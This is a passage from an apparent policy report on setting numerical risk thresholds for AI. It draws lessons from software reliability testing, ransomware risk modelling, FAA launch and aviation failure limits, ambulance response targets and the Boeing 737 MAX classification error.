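Even a perfectly valid test can establish only so much, and simple arithmetic gives the limit. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To show with confidence 1 − a that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials to make such a run of luck unlikely:

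(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ a

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small, gives

n ≈ ln(1/a) / p

For 95 percent confidence, the numerator, ln(1/0.05), is about 3, which gives the earlier figure of 300,000 consultations for a death rate of 1 in 100,000. For 99 percent confidence, the numerator is 4.6. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, a common requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners, the test then has to run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a failure. One failure during the test raises the total to about 6.6 billion hours.

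The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, so each must be extremely reliable.

Butler and Finelli (1993) came to the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system just met a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

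Butler and Finelli then examined two apparent solutions. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first correction to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

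The other option is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing also can't rule out shared failures at very low rates. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely find none. A safety plan in which one AI model checks another has the same problem, since both may have learned from much the same data.

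Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. A good record in earlier projects also gives only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12. This matters for management-based rules, which rely on companies following a good process.

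### What designers do instead

To cope with this limit, engineers who build critical software keep designs simple, change proven designs in small steps, and separate the safety functions from everything else. They also design the surrounding system to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection the plant needed had to come from additional, separate safety mechanisms.

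Civil aviation dropped its numerical limit on the probability of software errors because no method could verify with enough confidence that software met it. Its software standard prescribes good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities had required a very low failure probability, found that nobody could prove it, and accepted weaker evidence.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reported that others had used their earlier argument to defend the aviation standard, while some engineers they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. They disagreed with both groups. Anyone who prefers one set of practices to another has to argue that it makes accidents less likely, which is an argument about probability. They also complained that requirements had become stricter without a matching improvement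 in verification. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, but the one for a proposed later design only once in a billion. They suggested that a regulator might instead set a less strict requirement at first and openly treat the decision as a political judgement about acceptable risk.

Faster computers have shifted the limit somewhat. A company could quickly run the symptom checker on 4.6 million simulated emergencies, enough to show with 99 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than one case in a million. But somebody has to supply the correct answer for each case, and if doctors mislabel one in 10,000, the labels contain far more errors than the app is allowed to make. Littlewood and Strigini expected this problem, writing that fast simulation moves the doubt from the number of tests to the reliability of the test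 set-up.

The formula also makes two assumptions that can fail for AI. The first is that the system stays the same, but an update that changes the app's behaviour can make earlier trials worthless as evidence. The second is that failures occur at random, but a criminal who wants help with an attack searches for the one prompt in a million that gets past the safeguards, then reuses it and shares it. For this kind of misuse, the failure rate on random prompts is a poor measure of the risk, however many prompts the developer tries.

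Testing is therefore much better suited to common, accidental failures than to rare disasters or deliberate misuse. For the latter two, regulators need a way to estimate risks that nobody can observe directly.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

Reactor engineers dealt with rare accidents by breaking them into steps and estimating each step separately. SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, is trying to do the same for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out its general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks in nine risk models.

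The modellers first select scenarios that represent the wider range of attacks and build a model of each. They make baseline estimates for attacks with little or no help from AI and enter them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events before it. Then they choose indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores, and estimate how a given score changes each part of the network. Finally, they combine the estimates across experts and steps.

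The link between benchmark scores and attacks is the weakest part of this procedure, because there is little data on it. SaferAI relied on a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their own. Language models also produced estimates, and one expert checked those for implausible values.

A made-up example shows how small disagreements between experts can produce very different estimates of harm. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year without AI, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly loss is $50 million. One expert thinks AI will raise the number of attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 7 percent. The loss would then be $105 million, of which AI adds $55 million. A second expert puts both of the new figures a fifth lower, and a third puts them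 a fifth higher. Their estimates of the added loss are $17 million and $101 million. The gap is this large because the differences in the two inputs multiply, and subtracting the same baseline from each total increases the relative gap further.

If the errors in different steps are independent, some of them cancel out, but they may well not be independent. An expert who overestimates how useful AI is for finding victims may also overestimate how useful it is for breaking in. Touzet and colleagues criticise the lack of attention to such dependencies in published AI risk estimates, and they list establishing a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the main tasks for future research. Strigini (2025) gives software engineers a similar reason for caution in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observing that expensive analyses claiming that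 accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation are "so often wrong".

A rough model can still be more useful than a precise benchmark score, because its result is in units of harm and anyone can see the assumptions behind it. An expert who doubts the 7 percent success rate can replace it and recalculate. The threshold determines how precise the estimate has to be. If the regulator would accept up to $1 billion a year in added losses, all three experts' estimates lead to the same decision, but at a limit of $50 million, the decision depends on which expert the regulator believes.

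## Numerical thresholds: what they decide and where the numbers come from

A regulator that limits the losses from AI-assisted ransomware also has to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit. It could ban the model or ask the developer for more tests. A limit that suits one of these responses may be far too strict or too lax for the other.

### Triggers and acceptance limits

A trigger threshold determines which products the regulator examines further, and an acceptance threshold determines which products may go on sale. For the symptom checker, the regulator might test every app with more than 50,000 users (the trigger threshold) and reject any that makes more than 20 errors (the acceptance threshold). An app with 60,000 users may be safe, but the regulator would test it because a fault in it would affect many people.

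A trigger can be cruder than an acceptance threshold because a false alarm does less harm. Suppose 100 apps are on the market, five of them dangerous, and the trigger selects 60 apps, including all five. The regulator then tests 55 safe apps, which costs money but leaves them available to patients. If it banned every app above the same line, patients would lose those 55 apps. Missing a dangerous app is the more serious mistake, because then nobody tests it. Regulators therefore have reason to set triggers low and to use a metric that is inexpensive to measure and available early, even if it is only loosely related to harm.

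### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give each type of AI threshold a different role.

| Type | What it refers to | Recommended role |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used to train the model | An initial filter for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, such as better security |
| Capability threshold | Something the model can do | The main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause |
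| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | A basis for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration among several in release decisions |

Under this scheme, a compute threshold is only a trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, agrees. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a compute threshold may miss small models with dangerous capabilities and send evaluators too many large, harmless ones. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator with a fixed number of staff would have to raise the threshold or examine each model less thoroughly. But if training methods improve, the models just below a raised threshold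 may be more dangerous than the ones the old threshold was meant to cover.

A capability threshold might be the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, contagious pathogen. If a model crosses this threshold, its developer may still release it, but only with adequate safeguards. Crossing the threshold therefore triggers a requirement for safeguards, but does not by itself determine whether the model is acceptable.

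Capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' safety frameworks, partly because capability tests are less uncertain than risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible, not how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues add that this can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*, so they can also make a model look safer than it is.

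Every capability threshold implies a risk tolerance, even if the developer never states one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about a developer whose cyberattack threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" without defining "severe". The paper gives that developer a score of 4 percent for how it set its risk tolerance.

Risk thresholds make explicit how much risk a regulator will tolerate, and they can use the same unit for different dangers. A regulator that limits expected deaths can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. If it sets a separate capability threshold for each, it may accidentally accept far more risk from one than from the other. But risk estimates are unreliable, and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different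 steps of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should mainly help to set capability thresholds, which then guide decisions about individual models. Errors in the risk estimates still carry over, so estimates too poor to decide whether to release a model may also be too poor to set the threshold that decides it. The advantage is mostly practical, because a developer can set a capability threshold months ahead and have outsiders check the reasoning, while a release decision often has to be quick. Koessler and colleagues also want risk estimates to inform the capability threshold without determining it, which guards against bad estimates but also lets a company disregard estimates it finds inconvenient.

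### Red lines

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A red line, by contrast, forbids something regardless of the safeguards. For example, a regulator might ban symptom checkers from prescribing opioids, even if a company could show that its identity checks prevent nearly all abuse.

A limit on risk is rarely a red line in this sense. Koessler and colleagues describe systems with a top tier in which risk is "unacceptable under any circumstances", but a company whose product falls into that tier can add safeguards, estimate the risk again and move down a tier. A red line has to refer to something that safeguards don't change, such as a use or a capability.

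Red lines make most sense where the harm is irreversible and nobody can verify that the safeguards work. In such cases, the company itself decides what counts as "adequately mitigated". But a red line continues to forbid an activity after someone has found a way to do it safely, so it is important to weigh the benefits when drawing the line. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about the upper limit in ALARP systems. Regulators often say that benefits do not count above that limit, but this applies only once the limit has been set.

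### Ways to choose a level

One way to choose an acceptable level of risk is to look at the risks people already accept. British regulators, for example, have considered the risks of common activities such as driving. This comparison is weaker for AI misuse, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the victims of an attack on a hospital may never have used the AI model involved. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying the people affected as another starting point.

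Most regulators seem to have copied numbers from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. This may explain why so many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a yearly probability of 1 in a million is acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels requires at most 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Limits differ so much that someone looking for a precedent for AI could find one for almost any level.

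Cost-benefit analysis is rarer. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. If airlines earned $10 billion per death (an invented figure), a type of ship that earns $1 billion a year would be allowed to cause one death every ten years. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may not show up in revenue.

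The Dutch nuclear limit gives extra weight to large accidents, as the trial goals for US reactors did in 1980. It caps the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 10<sup>−5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup>. An accident that kills ten people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, while one that kills 100 must be 100 times less likely, at most once in ten million years.

The remaining method is expert judgement, which the NRC used to choose 0.1 percent of existing risks. Experts can say what precautions are achievable and how far off a risk estimate may be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises adding a margin of safety for such errors. For instance, if the true risk could be three times the estimate, a regulator might require the estimate to be no more than a third of the risk it would tolerate.

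Expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear, so Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the level. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) would also prefer this. Until regulators set a level, they want developers to publish their own risk tolerance and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

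### Why a number needs a scope

A numerical limit means little unless we know which risks it covers, as US rules for rocket launches show. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit the expected number of public casualties per launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together. The number in the rule more than tripled, but the total permitted across the three hazards rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

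The new rule was much more lenient for launches with one dominant hazard. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch*, one launch of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had a risk of 86 expected casualties per million launches, almost all from debris. This was nearly three times the old limit for debris, but it would have met the new combined limit.

Rounding loosened the rule further. The FAA expresses the new limit with one significant figure, as 1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down and passes. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant". The FAA replied that the estimates are too rough for the difference to matter. The Delta II rocket, for example, had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods put its probability of failure from under 2 percent to over 4 percent.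 The FAA was right about the estimates, but their roughness doesn't explain why it rounded in the operators' favour. ACTA had also suggested a limit of 9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is stricter and also has one significant figure.

The FAA took the level of 100 in a million from the Air Force and NASA. The Air Force had adopted it in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit. That many launches provide little evidence about which limit is right. If 5,000 launches had each carried a risk of 100 in a million, the expected number of casualties would have been 0.5, and the chance of no casualties would still have been at least 50%. The combined limit is still in force under *Safety criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations, along with a limit of 1 in a million per launch for any individual member of the public.

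AI thresholds need the same care. Campos and colleagues give the example of tolerating at most a 10 percent chance per year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If this limit applies to all models together, damage should occur at most about once a decade on average. If it applies to each of 20 models separately, and the risks are independent, the chance of damage in any given year could be as high as 88 percent.

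### Converting a tolerance into a capability threshold

An invented example shows how to get from an acceptable level of harm to a test score. Suppose attackers try to disable a power grid 20 times a year, and the regulator will tolerate at most 0.05 additional successes a year because of an AI model, or one every 20 years. If the model doesn't change the number of attempts, then:

added successes per year = attempts per year × increase in success rate

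The model may therefore raise the success rate by at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points. With 200 attempts a year, the limit falls to 0.025 percentage points.

Next, the regulator needs a test that shows how much a model would help. Suppose experts study a set of hacking tasks and make these estimates:

| Share of tasks the model completes | Increase in attackers' success rate |
|---|---|
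| 20% | 0.025 percentage points |
| 40% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.8 percentage points |

With the same tolerance and risk model, the capability threshold is 60 percent of the tasks if there are 20 attempts a year and 20 percent if there are 200. An AI model that completes half the tasks is therefore acceptable at 20 attempts a year but not at 200.

Governments may know more than developers about the number of attempts from intelligence work, and Caputo and colleagues propose that public AI safety institutes supply such information. The model itself may also change the number of attempts. Suppose 1 percent of attempts succeed without AI. If the model leads attackers to make five more attempts a year, it adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 successes a year, which uses up the whole tolerance even if the model doesn't improve anyone's hacking skills.

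Safeguards let a developer release a more capable model. A model that completes 80 percent of the tasks would add 20 × 0.008 = 0.16 successes a year if every attacker could use it. To bring this down to 0.05, the safeguards have to prevent about 69 percent of attackers from using it.

Campos and colleagues build their framework on this relationship. They turn a risk tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for a "key risk indicator" and one for a "key control indicator". In the power grid example, the risk indicator is the share of tasks the model completes, and the control indicator is the share of attackers the safeguards stop. Once the regulator sets the tolerance and either threshold, the other follows. In practice, developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they mostly have to limit capabilities.

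Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The developer must then maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly probability of causing $500 million in damage below 1 percent. If it can't reach that level, it must stop development until it can.

Together with the steps that Koessler and colleagues recommend, this gives a general procedure:

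1. State the tolerance, including the harm, the period, the territory and the models it covers.
2. Model the main routes from the AI system to the harm.
3. Divide the tolerance among these routes, like a budget.
4. For each route, find the test result at which a model would use up its share.
5. Work out how effective the safeguards must be for models above that result.
6. Test models during training and after release, and recalculate when attackers, tools or defences change.

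Step 4 is the hardest because, like SaferAI's cyberattack models, it lacks data. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts specific questions, such as which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. These tasks would form a benchmark whose scores could be related to real-world risk. The resulting threshold would still look more exact than it is, because it would be based on expert opinion.

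### Goodhart's law and crowding at the line

A threshold can also change the relationship it is based on. The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's failure to control inflation through targets for the money supply. He concluded that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control, because people behave differently when they know that the data they produce will count against them. This pattern, known as Goodhart's law, also affects AI benchmarks.

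From 1996, for example, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 2002 the government made the target a major part of its public ratings, and managers of the lowest-rated services risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports the results of an official investigation. Normally, the number of responses falls gradually as the response time increases. In some services it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. The investigators found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of the services.

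The target did improve the service, though. Only three services met it in the year to March 2001, but 26 of 31 did four years later. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6 percent, compared with total gains of up to 20 percent. Wales and Scotland had the same target without the public ratings, and ambulances there still reached fewer than 60 percent of these emergencies in time.

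Some of the distortion involved no false records. Staff complained that a crew who arrived after 8.01 minutes was counted as having failed, even if they saved the patient. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Each service also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion of calls classified this way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent across services.

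Companies could respond to a compute threshold in a similar way. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could cut it by a tenth to stay below the AI Act's threshold, then make up for the loss with better data, or by giving the finished model tools and more computing time for each answer. Campos and colleagues note that improvements after training can change a model's capabilities significantly. The company's report would be accurate, but the model might be just as dangerous as one above the threshold. Compute used to be a fairly good guide to capability partly because developers had no legal reason to use less of it. Crowding just below the threshold would also be harder to detect than in the ambulance data, because an ambulance service answers thousands of calls, whereas three or four models just under a compute threshold could be a coincidence.

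A developer benefits when its model scores low on tests for dangerous capabilities, so it may not try very hard to find out what the model can do. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, put as much effort into this as a real attacker would, and let outsiders run their own tests.

Another defence is to check a second metric closer to the harm. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how many cardiac arrest patients regain a pulse. If response times improve but this number doesn't, someone should look at how the ambulance service achieved its times. An AI regulator could likewise test a few models from just below the compute threshold. If they are as capable as the models above it, the threshold no longer separates more capable models from less capable ones.

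## Aviation: from an accident rate to one in a billion per flight hour

An airliner can fail in thousands of ways, from a broken reading lamp to the loss of every flight control. Early regulators told designers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, and to make sure that the aircraft could still land safely. They did not assign probabilities to failures. But later aircraft depended on more and more systems whose failure could cause a crash. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on systems rule 25.1309, the agency began assigning probabilities to failures in 1982 to keep this growth from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

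### The goal, the severity classes and the metric

The goal, stated in words, is that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. European regulators adopted the same principle in *System Design and Analysis*, a document from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the forerunner of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). To apply the principle, a manufacturer lists the aircraft's "failure conditions", which are the effects that one or more failures could have on the aircraft and the people in it, and assigns each one a severity class.

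| Class | Effect | How often it may happen | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
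| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion |

The rule states its limits only in words, such as "extremely improbable" for catastrophic conditions. The numbers are in the guidance, which manufacturers don't have to follow. The FAA regards meeting those numbers as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues find a similar mix of fixed rules and probabilities in all five industries they compare.

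The metric is the average probability per flight hour of one failure condition. Engineers usually calculate the chance of the condition during a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. A failure condition that occurs on four flights in a billion therefore meets the catastrophic limit if flights last four hours on average, but not if they last one hour.

Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to observe such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of its two hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the allowed rate. But if 1 in 100 single-system failures instead has a cause that disables both, such as a fire where their pipes run side by side, the aircraft loses both about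 once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

### Where one in a billion came from

British regulators worked out the numbers in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and for the national rules that followed. The FAA and the JAA describe the same steps:

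1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
3. New aircraft should be no worse, so all their system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and each gets an equal share of this total.

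1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The starting accident rate came from records. Airlines had carried passengers for about four decades by then, and an accident that happens once per million hours is common enough to count, since a fleet that flies ten million hours a year has about ten of them. The other inputs had much weaker support. The British regulators "roughly estimated" the share of accidents that systems caused, according to the FAA. The JAA describes the figure of 100 conditions as an arbitrary assumption, and step 3 is a value judgement.

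Accounts of the derivation also differ. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, systems caused four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators set the limit at one to make flying safer. New aircraft then had to be four times as safe as old ones, rather than equally safe. Both accounts lead to the same number, so one can't tell from the number alone how ambitious the regulators were.

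The last step was needed because the limit originally applied to all systems together, so nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. The British regulators found this impractical and gave each failure condition its own limit, which engineers could check separately. Changing the metric made the number 100 times smaller but did not change the intended level of safety.

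The drawback is that nobody has to add up the results. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA's rounding could increase the risk further, since the agency may accept 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10 percent chance of experiencing any given catastrophic failure condition over 30 years. Even with 100 such conditions per aircraft, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures in that time.

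The FAA says the numerical values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft in service remain acceptably safe. That safety record is good evidence for the whole approach, including the ban on single failures and the engineers' judgement, but it can't show how much the values contributed.

Other regulators have used the same metric with a different number. The MAA's *RA1230 Issue 6*, an earlier version of the British military rules, allowed technical faults to cause the loss of a military aircraft up to once in a million flying hours, ten times the civil total for aircraft systems.

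### Why software has no failure probability

The hydraulic calculation works because parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can observe. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it gives the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances recur. The JAA left software out of the probability calculations because nobody could feasibly assess how many errors remain after testing.

Manufacturers instead follow DO-178C, an industry standard that assigns software a "development assurance level" according to the severity of its possible failures. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe, B for hazardous effects, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. At higher levels, developers have to specify, review and test the software more thoroughly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, says the purpose is to give enough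 confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes.

The severity of a failure therefore determines two different requirements. If the failure could be catastrophic, the hardware has to meet a probability limit and the software has to reach level A. Reaching level A doesn't show that the software meets the probability limit, which complicates proposals, such as Levy and Perl's, to use aviation's number as a model for AI.

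The FAA makes similar exceptions elsewhere, keeping its goal but using other evidence where the usual metric doesn't work. It considers calculating the probability of crew errors infeasible, so it asks specialists to judge whether a crew could reasonably manage the task. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limits, because too many factors determine whether and how an evacuation happens, and accepts particular design features or reliability tests instead.

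### The Boeing 737 MAX and the wrong severity class

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. Both aircraft had a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could activate it.

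Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS movement as major. According to the Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing therefore didn't have to carry out two detailed analyses of how the failure could arise, which are required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The classification also set the limit at 1 failure in 100,000 flight hours, instead of the 1 in a billion allowed for catastrophic failures. A fleet that flies a million hours a year could comply with ten major failures a year, but with only one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic didn't apply either, although a design that relied on one sensor would have broken it.

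The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, which would make the failure manageable. If they didn't, the failure could kill everyone on board. US accident investigators at the NTSB were concerned that the pilots' responses in the two accidents had not matched the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments.

After the original safety assessment, Boeing also increased the tail movement that MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far more than the assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). AirlineRatings reports that, because of the lower severity class, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or examine what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly by mistake. Those tests were the most likely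 to reveal that the classification was wrong.

The Indonesian investigators also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a company that had supplied a component. But the case shows that a strict limit does not protect people if the manufacturer puts the failure in the wrong class. The JAA had described the classification of failures as "necessarily qualitative", so more accurate probability calculations would not have solved the problem. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA kept the probability limits and concentrated on the assumptions about how crews respond to failures. Manufacturers should now verify that a crew will recognise a failure and can respond in time, and change the design if not. A regulator who sets stricter limits for more severe AI harms would need similar checks, especially if companies classify their own products.

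### From the aircraft's limit to a neural network's error rate

Machine learning doesn't fit neatly into either the hardware or the software approach. A neural network is software, but developers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules, so they can't trace each part of its behaviour to a written requirement. They can measure how often it makes mistakes, though. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes systems that learn as a new challenge.

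EASA (2026) holds that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The required level of safety is therefore already settled, and the open question is what evidence would show that a learned component meets it. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the separate areas of aviation. The amount of evidence required would depend on how much authority the AI has and how serious its failures could be. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance for "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all.

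Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to derive a neural network's permitted error rate from the limit for the aircraft. In his example, a network detects "no entry" signs in video of the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can warn the crew. A missing warning is a minor failure because the pilots are also looking for the signs, so its limit is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. After analyzing everything that could prevent the warning, Pai sets a limit of 4 failures in 10,000 flights for the network's part of the system. He assumes that an aircraft meets two signs per flight, so the system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

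The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system recognises the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the requirement is:

P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ<sub>i=7…12</sub> C(12, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>12−i</sup> ≤ 0.0002

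C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The largest value of p that satisfies the requirement is about 12.4 percent, and Pai sets the limit at 10 percent to leave a margin. A network that misses one sign in ten is good enough here because the system doesn't rely on any single image.

Pai also calculates how many test images the developer needs. If the measured error rate should differ from the true rate by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, the number of independent images is:

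n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

With ε = 0.012 (half the margin between 10 and 12.4 percent) and δ = 0.001, the developer needs about 26,400 images, which is a practical number.

The calculation depends heavily on the misses being independent. The 12 images show the same sign a fraction of a second apart, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images or none, and the system fails in 10 percent of taxi operations, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He defends assuming independence to set the requirement, but says that developers must not rely on that assumption when they verify the finished system. To verify the limit of 2 in 10,000 directly with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 15,000 realistic taxi operations without a failure.

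The independence assumption would matter even more for more serious failures. Suppose a missed sign were catastrophic, and the limit for the system became a million times stricter. Under the same formula, the permitted error rate per image would fall only from 12.4 to about 1.6 percent. A developer might well achieve that, but checking the system limit directly would require about 15 billion taxi operations. The stricter limit would look easy to meet almost entirely because the formula treats the images as independent.

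Some learned components can be checked completely. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Designers can calculate a table of the best advice for every combination of positions and movements it covers, but the table is too large for current aircraft computers. Christensen and colleagues therefore train a small network to reproduce the table, compare its answers with every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a short list. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed. The best networks reproduce at least 97 percent of the table, and with the list the system gives the right answer for every entry.

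This method needs no estimate of the error rate, because the designers have checked every case in the table. But it works only where somebody can list all the cases and their correct answers, which nobody can do for photographs of runway signs. Christensen and colleagues also used simplified collision-avoidance systems, whose full versions have tables up to 10,000 times larger.

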